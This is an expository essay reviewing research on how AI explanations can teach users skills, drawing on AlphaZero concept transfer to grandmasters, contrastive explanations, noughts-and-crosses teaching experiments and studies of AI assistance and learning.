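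Williams and colleagues call this overgeneralisation, but whether it is a mistake depends on what the learner has to do next. Someone who had memorised ten colours would not know how to classify an eleventh vehicle in a new colour, while someone who relied on climate would probably be right. The researchers note that ignoring exceptions can help when observations are noisy. Ignoring them is riskier when the exceptions matter most, as when a doctor's rule of thumb fails for the few patients whom the usual treatment would harm.

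### Choosing examples, near misses and exceptions

A learner who sees a single example can't tell which of its features the rule depends on. The designer can help by varying everything the rule leaves out, and then removing the conditions in the rule one at a time. A case that lacks one condition but otherwise closely resembles an example is a *near miss*. Four cases are enough for the noughts-and-crosses rule:

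| X holds | O holds | X takes | X's lines needing one mark | O's lines needing one mark | Result | What the case adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 5 | 2, 9 | 7 | 2 | 0 | X wins | the example |
| 2, 4 | 5, 6 | 1 | 2 | 0 | X wins | X doesn't need the centre |
| 1, 5 | 2, 9 | 3 | 1 | 0 | draw | one line is not enough |
| 1, 5 | 6, 9 | 7 | 2 | 1 | O wins | O's line comes first |

The last row is a better near miss than the position with X on 1 and 9 because only one of O's marks has moved. Both break the same condition, but with X on 1 and 9, X has also lost the centre to O, and a beginner might blame the defeat on that. That position is more useful later, to check whether the learner can recognise the danger on a board that looks different.

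How a lesson should treat exceptions depends on whether a better rule covers them. The exceptions to the body rule pointed to the rule about feet, but the exceptions to the climate pattern had nothing in common. The designer should therefore first look for a property the exceptions share. If there is one, the lesson should include it and explain the exceptions directly, since people who explained the exceptional robots were less likely to keep the weaker rule.

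If the exceptions share nothing, it is better to list them separately and state how often the rule fails, since trying to explain them may only encourage the learner to invent a pattern. The list must also be short enough to remember. A rule that works in eight cases out of ten is worth teaching if the learner knows about the other two and has a fallback, such as looking the case up or asking someone, when she can't tell whether the rule applies.

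This advice is inferred from experiments in which people wrote or spoke their own explanations of artificial categories. Neither study tested ready-made explanations with different sets of examples, so a designer should try a set of cases on a few learners before relying on it.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero had learned

A designer can choose near misses only for properties she can identify, and an agent may have learned some that nobody has named. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became stronger at chess than any human by playing against itself. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath and colleagues found that they could predict many human chess concepts from the activity inside AlphaZero's neural network, although the program had never seen a human game. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*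 (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched the same kind of activity for concepts that humans lack, and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

They began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. The stronger version was 75 Elo points ahead, which means it would score about 61% in a match between the two. These positions were therefore likely to involve something AlphaZero had learned late in its training.

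For each position, they took the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred and one or more lines that it rejected. The network represents every position along a line as a long list of numbers, *z*. A concept, in their definition, is another list of numbers, *v*, that gives each position a score: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. The score must be at least as high on the preferred line as on the rejected one at every step *t*:

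*v* · *z*⁺(*t*) ≥ *v* · *z*⁻(*t*)

Suppose each position is described by just two numbers. The preferred line goes through (3, 1) and (4, 2), and the rejected line goes through (1, 1) and (2, 5). The concept (1, 0) gives the preferred line scores of 3 and 4 and the rejected line scores of 1 and 2, so it passes. The concept (0, 1) gives scores of 1 and 2 against 1 and 5, so it fails at the second step, where the preferred line scores lower. A list of zeros would also pass, so a useful concept must score the preferred line strictly higher in at least one position. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

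The real lists had 16,384 numbers, so many concepts could satisfy the condition. Schut and colleagues looked for the one whose entries had the smallest possible sum of absolute values, which tends to make most entries zero. They also added rejected lines that branched off at later moves, so a concept had to pass more comparisons. They worked with two layers of the network in which AlphaZero's games varied in more independent directions than grandmasters' games did (8,269 against 7,857 in one layer, and 6,771 against 6,544 in the other).

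Many of the resulting concepts were useless to a learner because they were already familiar or applied to only one position. Two filters removed most of these. The first tested whether a concept could be taught to a machine. For each concept, the researchers collected *prototypes*, other positions in which the same inequality held. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of these positions. The researchers trained it on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

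The second filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues tried to reconstruct each concept from the main directions of variation in human games, and again from those in AlphaZero's games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the better reconstruction however many directions were used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so about 17 of every 1,000 original concepts would have survived both filters. But because the filter compared games rather than players' understanding, a concept could pass if grandmasters knew the idea but rarely played that way.

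The four grandmasters were all current or former world champions. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept, and no two had the same set. They first solved the puzzles on their own, then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
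|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four improved, though the fourth only slightly. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. That standard error looks too small, because eight whole-number gains, three ties and two losses that average 0.85 must have a standard error of at least about 0.3. The gain may well be real, but the evidence for it is weaker than reported. The researchers regard the study as a proof of concept.

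The study also had no control group. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and last stages at random, but with only four puzzles per concept at each stage, one set could easily have been harder than the other. The grandmasters may also have just learned to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility but reply that players at this level look for unobvious ideas all the time. In a fairer test, some grandmasters would have seen AlphaZero's lines from unrelated positions before the final puzzles.

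They did make that comparison with the machine student. Training on a concept's prototypes helped it more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games, both on that concept and on random positions. Some of what the machine learned was therefore not specific to the concept, and the same could be true of what the grandmasters learned.

### A lesson without words

Schut and colleagues deliberately gave the grandmasters no name or description for any concept, because words tend to pull a new idea back towards familiar ones and a written description could be wrong. One of their puzzles shows how much a description could add. White's natural move is to put a bishop on e3. AlphaZero first plays it to g5, so that Black attacks it by advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreats it to e3. A few moves later White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop. White then stands better because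 the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable, but would be lost if the pawn were not there. A reader who knows that the pawn on h6 is decisive can look for it in other games.

But the pawn is specific to this puzzle. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move that prepares the sacrifice of a pawn near White's own king. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be clear what the two puzzles have in common. They describe the concept as using the opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive purposes, often by improving the placement of one's own pieces. That description would fit a lot of good chess. They also found statistical links between the concept and existing named concepts for gaining space and recapturing pieces. Studying the concept took one grandmaster's score from none out of four to two out of four, so the grandmaster may have learned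 some of it without an adequate description.

Words may be hard to find because the network's later layers don't divide chess up as people do. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different network, which plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but its deeper layers did so with only 50% to 65% accuracy.

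A player who learns a concept only from examples may be able to use it without knowing when it no longer applies. The grandmasters saw only positions in which AlphaZero's plan worked, and no near misses in which a similar plan would fail. The final puzzles came from the same concepts, so the study couldn't show whether the grandmasters would apply a concept too widely. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero and see its replies, which would show them some near misses.

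*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes a dialogue in which the machine gives examples of a chess concept and quizzes the person to find gaps in their understanding. The person then predicts whether the concept applies to new positions, and the machine's own classifications serve as the correct answers. If some of those positions resemble the examples but don't fit the concept, a person who has learned the concept too broadly will get them wrong.

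## Fitting the explanation to what the user knows

A beginner at noughts and crosses who believes that corners are the best squares will readily accept the agent's move to 7, which is a corner. A justification need not address this belief, but a teaching explanation must, because on her own she might have taken 3, another corner, and drawn the game.

A justification therefore has to connect with what the user already accepts, such as a rule she knows or a source she trusts. A teaching explanation has to supply what she lacks or correct what she misunderstands. To write a teaching explanation, a designer needs to know what the user would have done without the agent, and preferably why.

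An explanation can use that choice as its *foil*, the alternative it compares the decision with. "Why 7?" then becomes "Why 7 rather than 3?" The answer can skip what the two moves have in common and go straight to where she went wrong.

### Predicting what the user would have chosen

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, tested whether people learn more when an AI predicts their likely choice and explains why its own is better. Their participants read descriptions of fictional people and chose the best of seven exercises for each. The method uses two models that score an exercise in the same way:

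score = *w*₁*g*₁ + *w*₂*g*₂ + … 

Each *g* measures how well the exercise matches the person in one respect, such as intensity, a goal like building muscle, or a preference for exercising indoors. Each *w* is the weight of that respect. The two models differ only in their weights. The expert model learned its weights from 322 comparisons of exercises by a specialist in kinesiology, the study of human movement. The layperson model learned from 100 choices by 20 people without that training. An explanation then takes four steps:

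1. The expert model picks the exercise with the highest score, and the AI recommends it.
2. The layperson model picks its own highest-scoring exercise, leaving out the recommended one. This is the foil.
3. For both exercises, a program multiplies each match by the expert's weight, and then subtracts the foil's results from those of the recommended exercise. A positive difference is an advantage of the recommendation, and a negative one is an advantage of the foil.
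4. A language model, GPT-4, turns the differences into text. It first acknowledges any advantage of the foil and then explains only the respects in which the recommendation is better.

One of the fictional people is Natalie, a retired 62-year-old who gets little exercise. She wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and she likes indoor and group activities. The AI recommends pilates, and the predicted human choice is resistance training. With invented numbers, and with matches simplified to a scale from 0 to 1, the calculation could look like this:

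| Respect | Expert's weight | Layperson's weight | Pilates | Resistance training | Difference, by expert's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Muscle | 2 | 3 | 0.5 | 1 | −1 |
| Flexibility | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | +2 |
| Indoors | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Group | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Pilates scores 7 to resistance training's 6 with the expert's weights, but 6.5 to 7 with the layperson's. Only two respects have a nonzero difference, so the text needs to cover only those. The study's explanation presented muscle building as a possible advantage of resistance training, then described how pilates improves flexibility. A *one-sided* explanation of the same recommendation covered intensity, goals and preferences, all in favour of pilates, and never mentioned resistance training.

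The layperson's weights are used in choosing the foil but not in the third step. The explanation therefore covers how the exercises differ, but not why people tend to choose the wrong one. A reader who picked resistance training because she didn't know that pilates does more for flexibility gets the fact she was missing. A reader who knew this but thought muscle mass mattered more learns only that the AI weighs the two differently. To correct her, the explanation would also have to justify the weight the AI gives to flexibility.

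### What the comparison taught

Buçinca and colleagues analysed the results of 628 people, whom they had randomly assigned to five groups. Everyone did five tasks alone, then 14 tasks with whatever help their group received, then another five alone. Three groups saw comparisons, with the predicted human choice, a random exercise or their own choice as the foil. Those in the last of these groups had to choose before they saw the AI's recommendation, and if they had already picked the same exercise, they got a one-sided explanation. The scores are the share of correct answers in the final five tasks, adjusted for how well people did in the first five:

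| Help during the 14 tasks | Unaided score afterwards |
|---|---|
| Comparison with the predicted choice | 0.47 |
| Comparison with the participant's own choice | 0.43 |
| Comparison with a random exercise | 0.41 |
| One-sided explanation | 0.39 |
| No AI | 0.32 |

All three kinds of comparison led to significantly higher scores than no AI, but the one-sided explanation did not. The predicted foil also did significantly better than the one-sided explanation (p = 0.02). The difference was 0.4 of a question on a five-question test, after 14 short lessons. The evidence that the prediction has to be good is weaker, because the predicted foil's lead over a random one was only marginally significant (p = 0.09). Perhaps this is because almost any exercise on the list suits a person in some way. In medicine, by contrast, a random treatment would often be absurd, so comparing it with the right one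 would teach a doctor nothing.

Using the participant's own choice as the foil was not significantly better than the one-sided explanation or significantly different from the predicted foil, even though nobody has to guess that choice. People in this group also felt less competent and less free to decide than those who saw a comparison before choosing. A designer can therefore try a predicted foil first, particularly if users would resent having every choice corrected.

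While the AI was present, the predicted foil had no such advantage. Participants who saw it chose correctly in 56% of cases, against 58% with the one-sided explanation. The AI was wrong in four of the 14 tasks, and in those both groups followed it 58% of the time. The comparison thus helped participants learn but didn't help them judge the AI's recommendations. The study's design may have contributed, because the AI's wrong recommendations were the mistakes that laypeople were most likely to make. In those tasks, the explanation gave reasons for choosing a common error over a rarer one, which would have confirmed the misconception of a user who trusted it.

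Mentioning the foil can also draw people to the wrong answer. When participants rejected the AI's recommendation, they were more likely to pick the foil if the explanation had mentioned it. The comparison also suited some people better than others. With the predicted foil, people who scored high on a questionnaire about considering evidence against their own views reached 0.52, while the others reached 0.42. How competent participants felt did not correlate with how much they learned, so asking them would not have revealed who needed a different explanation.

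The comparisons with no AI need some caution, because the researchers excluded people who did very badly on the 14 tasks only from the groups with AI. This could have made those groups look better, though it should matter less for comparisons between explanations. The study also covered only one type of task and tested people immediately afterwards.

A designer can get a predicted foil from several sources. The AI's second choice is the easiest to compute, but it matched the predicted human choice only 63% of the time in a check on sets of fictional people. Records of decisions that people made without help are better. Where official guidelines exist, as in much of medicine, the foil can be what they recommend. Buçinca and colleagues expect a model of the individual user to work better still, since the 20 laypeople often disagreed with each other.

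### When an explanation does harm

A teaching explanation can address exactly what the user lacks and still be too much for her to learn. Ai and colleagues, whose program learned the rule about pairs in noughts and crosses, proposed a simple measure of whether an explanation helps:

effect = accuracy on new problems after studying examples with the explanation − accuracy after studying the examples alone

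An explanation is beneficial if its effect is positive and harmful if its effect is negative. They also proposed a *cognitive window*, two limits that an explanation must stay within to help.

The first limit is on how much a learner must search to find the rule. Ai and colleagues treat a rule as a set of clauses. Each clause follows one of *m* templates, and has a conclusion and up to *j* conditions, each of which uses one of *p* basic ideas. A clause can then take *m* × *p*^(1 + *j*) forms, and a rule with *n* clauses can take

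(*m* × *p*^(1 + *j*))^*n*

forms. Their program had four templates, two basic ideas (making a move and counting pairs) and at most two conditions per clause, which gives 4 × 2³ = 32 forms for each clause. A rule with two clauses is one of 32² = 1,024 possible rules, and a rule with seven clauses is one of about 34 billion. If the number is too large for a group of people, an explanation of the rule should make them worse.

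The second limit is on how much work it takes to apply the rule. Ai and colleagues estimate this by counting the symbols a program must handle as it carries the rule out. A noughts-and-crosses board counts as 10 symbols, one for each square and one for the board itself. To make a move, the program first states the request, with the action, the board and a blank for the result (1 + 10 + 1 = 12). It then states the action with both the old and new boards (1 + 10 + 10 = 21) and confirms that it has succeeded (1), for a total of 34. A rule can help only if applying it takes sufficiently less work than solving the problem with just the basic rules of the game. Counting pairs can save work because the player no longer has to play out every reply.

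They first tested these ideas on undergraduates, schoolchildren and online workers playing ordinary noughts and crosses, and found no consistent effect. Many of the adults already played well, and the children had trouble taking in so much information. For later trials, they disguised the game as the *Island Game*, which few people would recognise as noughts and crosses. Players take turns claiming nine territories on three islands, and win by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. Each territory corresponds to a square, and each way of winning corresponds to a line.

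Participants first chose moves in 15 positions, of which they could win five in one move, five in two and five in three. They then practised on nine positions and learned the right answer each time. Half also saw words and pictures, based on the program's rules, explaining why the right move worked and the wrong one didn't. Finally, all participants chose moves in rotated and flipped versions of the first 15 positions. Ai and colleagues analysed the 58 of 90 online workers whose first scores were near the average, 29 in each group.

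| Win in | What the program's rule requires | Effect of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| one move | complete a line | no significant effect |
| two moves | make two pairs and leave the opponent none | beneficial (p = 0.028) |
| three moves | make one pair, and after the opponent's block make two | harmful (p = 0.005) |

The second limit applies to the first row, because applying the rule is the same as looking for a win. The rule in the second row is short and saves work. The rule in the third row has seven clauses, and people who saw it explained did worse than people who studied the examples alone. Ai and colleagues think the people who saw the explanation learned only part of the rule. Someone who remembers "make one pair" but forgets what has to follow will make pairs that the opponent blocks.

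Participants' descriptions of their moves support this. None of the 86 answers about three-move wins reached the top two levels on the researchers' scale, although the researchers mostly asked about moves that participants had got wrong or hesitated over. They used such answers to estimate that the online workers could handle two clauses and that a group of students could handle four.

These estimates came from the same trials that the limit was supposed to predict, so the trials are not an independent test of the limit. Counting the other rules it could have been is also an odd way to measure the difficulty of a rule that someone has been told. The length of the explanation, or the number of moves a player has to imagine, might account for the harm equally well. The trial with students had only nine left in the analysis and showed no clear effect. Still, the result for online workers shows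 that a correct explanation can be worse than none, so a designer should compare it with examples alone.

Ai and colleagues also suggest working out a learner's mistake from her own moves rather than relying on what most people do. In one Island Game position, a participant could have won at once by completing an island, but instead stopped the opponent from completing another. From this single move, a learning program derived the strategy of keeping the opponent off that island. An explanation for this player could point out that winning takes priority over blocking. But one move fits many strategies, and the participant may just have overlooked the win, so using several moves would be safer.

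### Teaching the parts in order

If a rule has too many parts to learn at once, a designer can teach some of them first. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) tried this with sorting in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*. Merge sort, an efficient sorting method, builds on a simpler skill called merging, which combines two rows that are already in order. To merge the rows (4, 6) and (2, 5), you compare the first number in each, take the smaller, and repeat, which gives (2, 4, 5, 6). Merge sort starts with single items and merges them into longer and longer rows.

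If a learner can already merge, the description of sorting can treat merging as a single step. In the program the researchers used, this cut the sorting rule from five clauses to three, though it added two ideas to the six the learner could choose from. By a simplified version of their count, the number of possibilities to search falls from 6⁵ = 7,776 to 8³ = 512.

The participants worked with pictures of fruit and a balance that showed which of two pieces was heavier, so they couldn't read off the order. Half learned merging first and half learned sorting first. Within each half, some also saw explanations of merging. Ai and colleagues analysed 79 of the 124 participants, again leaving out those whose scores on a preliminary test were far from the average. Those who learned merging first did significantly better on the final sorting test (p = 0.001).

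The order in which people learned the skills may not be the only reason. Everyone took the sorting test last, so those who learned sorting first had the merging lessons between their practice and the test. This gave them more time to forget sorting, and the researchers acknowledge that they could not rule out such effects.

The explanations had no significant effect on either merging or sorting scores, but Ai and colleagues found changes in how people sorted. Two groups of 20 learned merging first. In the group that saw explanations, the number who used something like quicksort, another efficient method, rose from seven in practice to 13 in the test. In the group that didn't, the number who used something like merge sort rose from two to nine. The researchers inferred these methods from which fruits people compared, and highlighted the method with the clearest change in each group, so the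 results only weakly suggest that explanations affect which method a learner adopts.

Both the Island Game and the sorting study used explanations worded from templates that people had written by hand. Language models can write fluent explanations, but these can still be too long or too short for the reader. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) had language models write and score explanations of learned rules. It compared people who studied alone with people who read either these explanations or concise ones by experts, and concluded that the generated explanations were not yet enough to teach the strategy.

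### Why help for a novice can hinder an expert

The size of explanation that suits a reader changes as she learns. Education researchers have studied this since the 1990s as the *expertise reversal effect*, in which the teaching method that works better for novices works worse than the alternative for people who know more. Kalyuga (2007) reviews the research in *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction* and attributes the effect to the limits of working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold and use at one time. A novice has no framework for the problem, so guidance saves her a lot of searching. Someone who has a framework must read the guidance and fit it to what she already knows, which takes up working memory she could have used for the problem.

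Learning & the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All* describes a meta-analysis by Tetzlaff and colleagues of 60 studies with almost 6,000 people. Learners who knew little did better with more support, by about half a standard deviation, while those who knew more did better with less.

The most relevant experiment, reported in *The expertise reversal effect concerning instructional explanations* (2012), tested explanations themselves. In it, 93 students learned about statistical data analysis from a text and a computer program, with or without explanations. The researchers created "experts" by giving some students, chosen at random, a version of the text with extra examples and illustrations. The expertise reversal effect appeared in a test of *transfer*, which means using what one has learned on some cases to solve cases that look different, but not in a test of how much students remembered.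 Because the assignment was random, differences in talent are an unlikely cause. The experiment also suggests that a better introduction can be enough to change whether a learner needs explanations.

According to the Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications*, an "expert" in this research is someone who knows the specific task, whatever their professional standing. An experienced surgeon can be a novice at reading the output of a new scanner, so a designer shouldn't choose the explanation by job title. The designer can learn more by first giving the user two or three problems to solve, and the answers will also show which mistakes to address. As the user improves, the explanation should leave out the steps she now gets right on her own.

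### Expertise and trust

These experiments measured learning, so they don't establish that extra detail makes an expert a worse judge of a decision. Expertise also changes how readily people accept justifications.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, compared 47 professionally trained tutors with 48 people recruited online. Each read a tutor's praise for a student and judged whether it was effective. Effective praise is specific and credits the student's effort, so "good job" is not enough. Everyone first went through a short lesson on this. They then judged 20 cases without AI and 80 with GPT-4's verdict, which was right 80% of the time. Depending on the case, they saw the verdict alone, with written reasoning, with the relevant words highlighted, or with both. The figures with AI are averages over these four displays:

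| | Tutors, no AI | Tutors, with AI | Laypeople, no AI | Laypeople, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 69.6% | 71.6% | 71.4% | 75.5% |
| Errors where the AI was wrong | 51.6% | 69.6% | 53.6% | 79.6% |
| Errors where the AI was right | 25.1% | 18.1% | 22.3% | 10.8% |

The tutors resisted the AI more, both when it was wrong and when it was right. Because it was usually right, this cost them more than it gained, and the laypeople ended up more accurate. Over the whole experiment, including the cases without AI, all three differences between the groups were significant. (Both groups would have done better still by following the AI every time.)

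These results don't show that experts use AI badly. The tutors deferred to the AI less than the laypeople did, even though their training had not made them measurably more accurate than the laypeople when working without AI. They were also younger, averaging 22 years old against 39, which could account for some of the difference. An expert who does judge better than the AI would have good reason to overrule it.

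Written reasoning made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong, while highlighting had no significant effect in either case. With written reasoning alone, the tutors and the laypeople no longer differed significantly. But the tutors also accepted more wrong verdicts than they did with the verdict alone, so getting sceptical professionals to agree more often isn't necessarily an improvement. It would be better to give them something their training lets them check, such as the exact words that make the praise ineffective and the guideline those words break. A layperson who tends to accept everything has more need to know how often the AI is wrong in such cases.

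### One move for two players

In noughts and crosses, the beginner who likes corners needs a comparison with the move she would probably have made, and can't be expected to know what a pair is. An explanation of 7 for her could be:

> You might have taken 3 because it is a corner. That gives X one line that needs one more mark, 3-5-7, and O blocks it by taking 7. Taking 7 instead gives X two such lines, 1-4-7 and 3-5-7. O can block only one and has no line of its own to complete, so X wins next turn.

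A strong player already looks for two pairs, and would probably have taken 4 or 7 herself. What she may not know is where O went wrong earlier in the game. An explanation for her could be:

> Playing 7 makes two pairs, as playing 4 would. O's losing move was 2, because after X opens in a corner, O can draw only by taking the centre.

The first sentence is all the justification she needs, since she can check the pairs at a glance. The second teaches her something she can use the next time she plays O.

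## Presenting the explanation so that the user learns

The explanation for the beginner who likes corners names the winning square, so she has nothing left to find. The same lesson could leave the square out:

> Look for a square that gives X two lines that each need one more mark. Before you take it, check that O will have no line that needs just one more.

A beginner who follows this has to try squares until she reaches 4 or 7, the same search she will have to do in her next game. But the text is useless as a justification, because it contains no decision to accept or reject. The designer of a teaching explanation can show the decision first, show it after the user has tried the problem, or leave it out.

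### Explanations with and without a recommendation

*Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) tested all three arrangements with an online nutrition quiz. In each question, participants saw two meals and chose the one with more fat, protein, fibre or carbohydrate. The answer depended on one fact, such as that avocados are a significant source of fat. Each fact came up in three different questions. The first measured what participants already knew, the second came with some form of help, and the third measured what they had learned.

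The help came from a simulated AI called the Meal Assistant. Gajos and Mamykina told participants that it was usually right, though it was always right. They measured learning as a share of the possible improvement, as Mayne and colleagues did for predictions, so someone who went from 50% to 75% would get 0.5. If the score fell, they divided the drop by the initial score. They calculated improvement on the second question in the same way.

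In every experiment, participants also answered some questions without the AI, then saw whether they were right, with or without the explanation. The last two columns show how much they learned from these questions.

| Help from the AI | People | Improvement with help | Learning | Learning from "correct" or "not quite" | Learning from that plus an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation before the choice | 251 | 0.341 | 0.206 | 0.189 | 0.325 |
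| Own choice first, then recommendation and explanation | 268 | 0.391 | 0.121 | 0.157 | 0.354 |
| Explanation alone | 221 | 0.422 | 0.342 | 0.138 | 0.320 |

All three kinds of help improved people's choices while the help was available. But when the AI gave a recommendation, people learned no more than they did from hearing whether they were right. They learned significantly more when it gave only the explanation, and a replication with new participants had the same result.

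The experiments compared the explanation alone and the recommendation with an explanation to the same two baselines, but never directly to each other. The screens also differed, with green arrows pointing to the explanation in the third experiment and to the recommended answer in the other two. Leaving out the recommendation didn't make choices worse, perhaps because the explanation was so close to the answer. A person who reads that avocados are fatty and sees avocado in one of the meals has almost been told which to choose, whereas a chess player who reads that her opponent's king has no escape square still has a lot to work out.

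The last column shows that seeing the answer doesn't always prevent learning. People who chose a meal, found out whether they were right and then read the explanation learned about as much as people who got the explanation alone. In the second experiment people also chose first, but they learned nothing extra from the AI. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that these people may have accepted or rejected the AI's suggestion without working through it, or paid less attention to advice from an AI than to feedback on their answer. So if a designer knows the right answer, as in an exercise, it seems better to tell the user whether she was right and why than to let her swap her answer for the AI's.

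### Why the answer can get in the way

Gajos and Mamykina hypothesize that a person who has the answer can act on it without thinking about the explanation, while a person without it has to work out what the explanation implies. They took the idea partly from a navigation experiment by Dey and colleagues, in which some people saw their position on a map and others also saw arrows showing where to turn. Both groups found their way equally well, but those without arrows learned more about the route.

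The hypothesis fits what psychologists call the *self-explanation effect*, which is that people tend to learn more from material when they explain it to themselves. For example, the participants who explained why robots were glorps or drents found the rule about feet more often. Someone who gets a fact about avocados and must choose a meal has to work out part of the explanation herself, because she has to link the fact to the choice.

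Gajos and Mamykina measured only what people learned, not how hard they thought. They mention a chess study in which people did learn from recommended moves with explanations, and suspect that chess players think about the position anyway. In the exercise experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people learned from comparisons even though they could see the recommendation. So showing the AI's answer probably harms learning most when the user has no other reason to think.

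People who said they enjoy mental effort learned more from explanation alone (a learning score of 0.388) than the rest did (0.255). The two groups learned about equally from feedback with an explanation, which makes that the safer choice for a mixed audience.

### Practising with an assistant at hand

Users of an AI assistant can ask for the answer, the explanation or both, so researchers can't fully control which they get. In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) separates experiments that randomly assigned the assistant's design from those that randomly assigned only access to an assistant. The access experiments show what happens when people can use an assistant as they like, but the results conflict.

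In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 programmers learning Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and a randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant that would write the complete code on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, those who had the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%, so the 17% drop that Shen and Tamkin report is in percentage points, or about a quarter of the score without AI. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without the assistant had run into more errors during the tasks, and Shen and Tamkin think they learned by fixing them.

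*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 participants in total. In each, a randomly assigned group practised with GPT-5 in a sidebar, then lost access to it without warning and had to solve three more problems alone. The researchers had given the assistant the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply.

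| Practice problems | People analysed | Solved alone after AI | Solved alone, never had AI | Skipped after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first row exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three practice problems, but weak participants with the AI could reach three by copying. This rule and an attention check together removed 26% of the group without AI and only 3% of the group with it. In the second experiment they used a pretest instead. The gap in solved problems shrank from 17 points to six but was still significant, while the difference in skipped problems was not significant.

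*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found the opposite. It gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. A randomly chosen half were allowed to use AI, and about 70% of them did. On a test without AI straight afterwards, the group without access scored 56.3% and the group with access scored 7.2 percentage points higher, a difference of 0.28 standard deviations (0.27 in the July version of the paper). A week later the lead was 3.9 points, or 0.21 standard deviations, and was no longer statistically significant at the 5% level (p = 0.068).

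The first of these results may be too high, because students with AI access broke the rules of the first test more often. Without the students who admitted to this, the lead falls to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody broke the rules a week later, so that test is the cleaner measure, even though its result is less certain.

Participants' incentives may partly explain the conflict. The students were asked to learn, and they earned lottery tickets for correct test answers. Shen and Tamkin paid programmers a flat fee and told them to finish as fast as they could, and Liu and colleagues paid people the same amount however many problems they solved. The material also differed. A student can learn facts about gene editing by reading a good explanation, but calculating with fractions and finding faults in code take practice, which people could skip by letting the assistant do the work. None of these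 experiments separates the effect of incentives from that of the material.

The user's existing knowledge may also matter. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) describes a three-month experiment by Autor and colleagues in which patent lawyers drafted with AI. On a later task without AI, senior lawyers did better than those who had never had it, but junior lawyers on average did not. Perhaps a senior lawyer can tell what is good about a finished draft, while a junior needs someone to point it out.

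### People who ask for answers and people who ask for help

In the groups that had AI, people who used it to understand the problem generally did better afterwards than people who had it do the work. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the ones above because people chose how to use the AI, and a keen or able student may both ask better questions and learn more.

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the programmers who had the assistant and sorted them by what they did:

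| What the programmer did | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a little at first, then had the AI write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had the AI find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code alone | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
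| Had the AI write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The groups are tiny, and the last has only two people. But those two had the complete answer before they asked anything, so it is at least possible to learn well with the answer visible. They differed from the people in the first row only in what they did after getting the answer.

In the second experiment by Liu and colleagues, 61% of participants with AI said they had mainly used it to get answers. They later solved 65% of the problems on their own, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%. The harm seems concentrated among people who asked for solutions. But the group that never had the AI solved 77%, while 37 people who had it but said they didn't use it solved 89%. Those 37 were probably better at fractions or more motivated to begin with, although the easy pretest hadn't shown it. If so, differences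 between people could also account for much of the 11-point gap between those who asked for hints and those who asked for answers.

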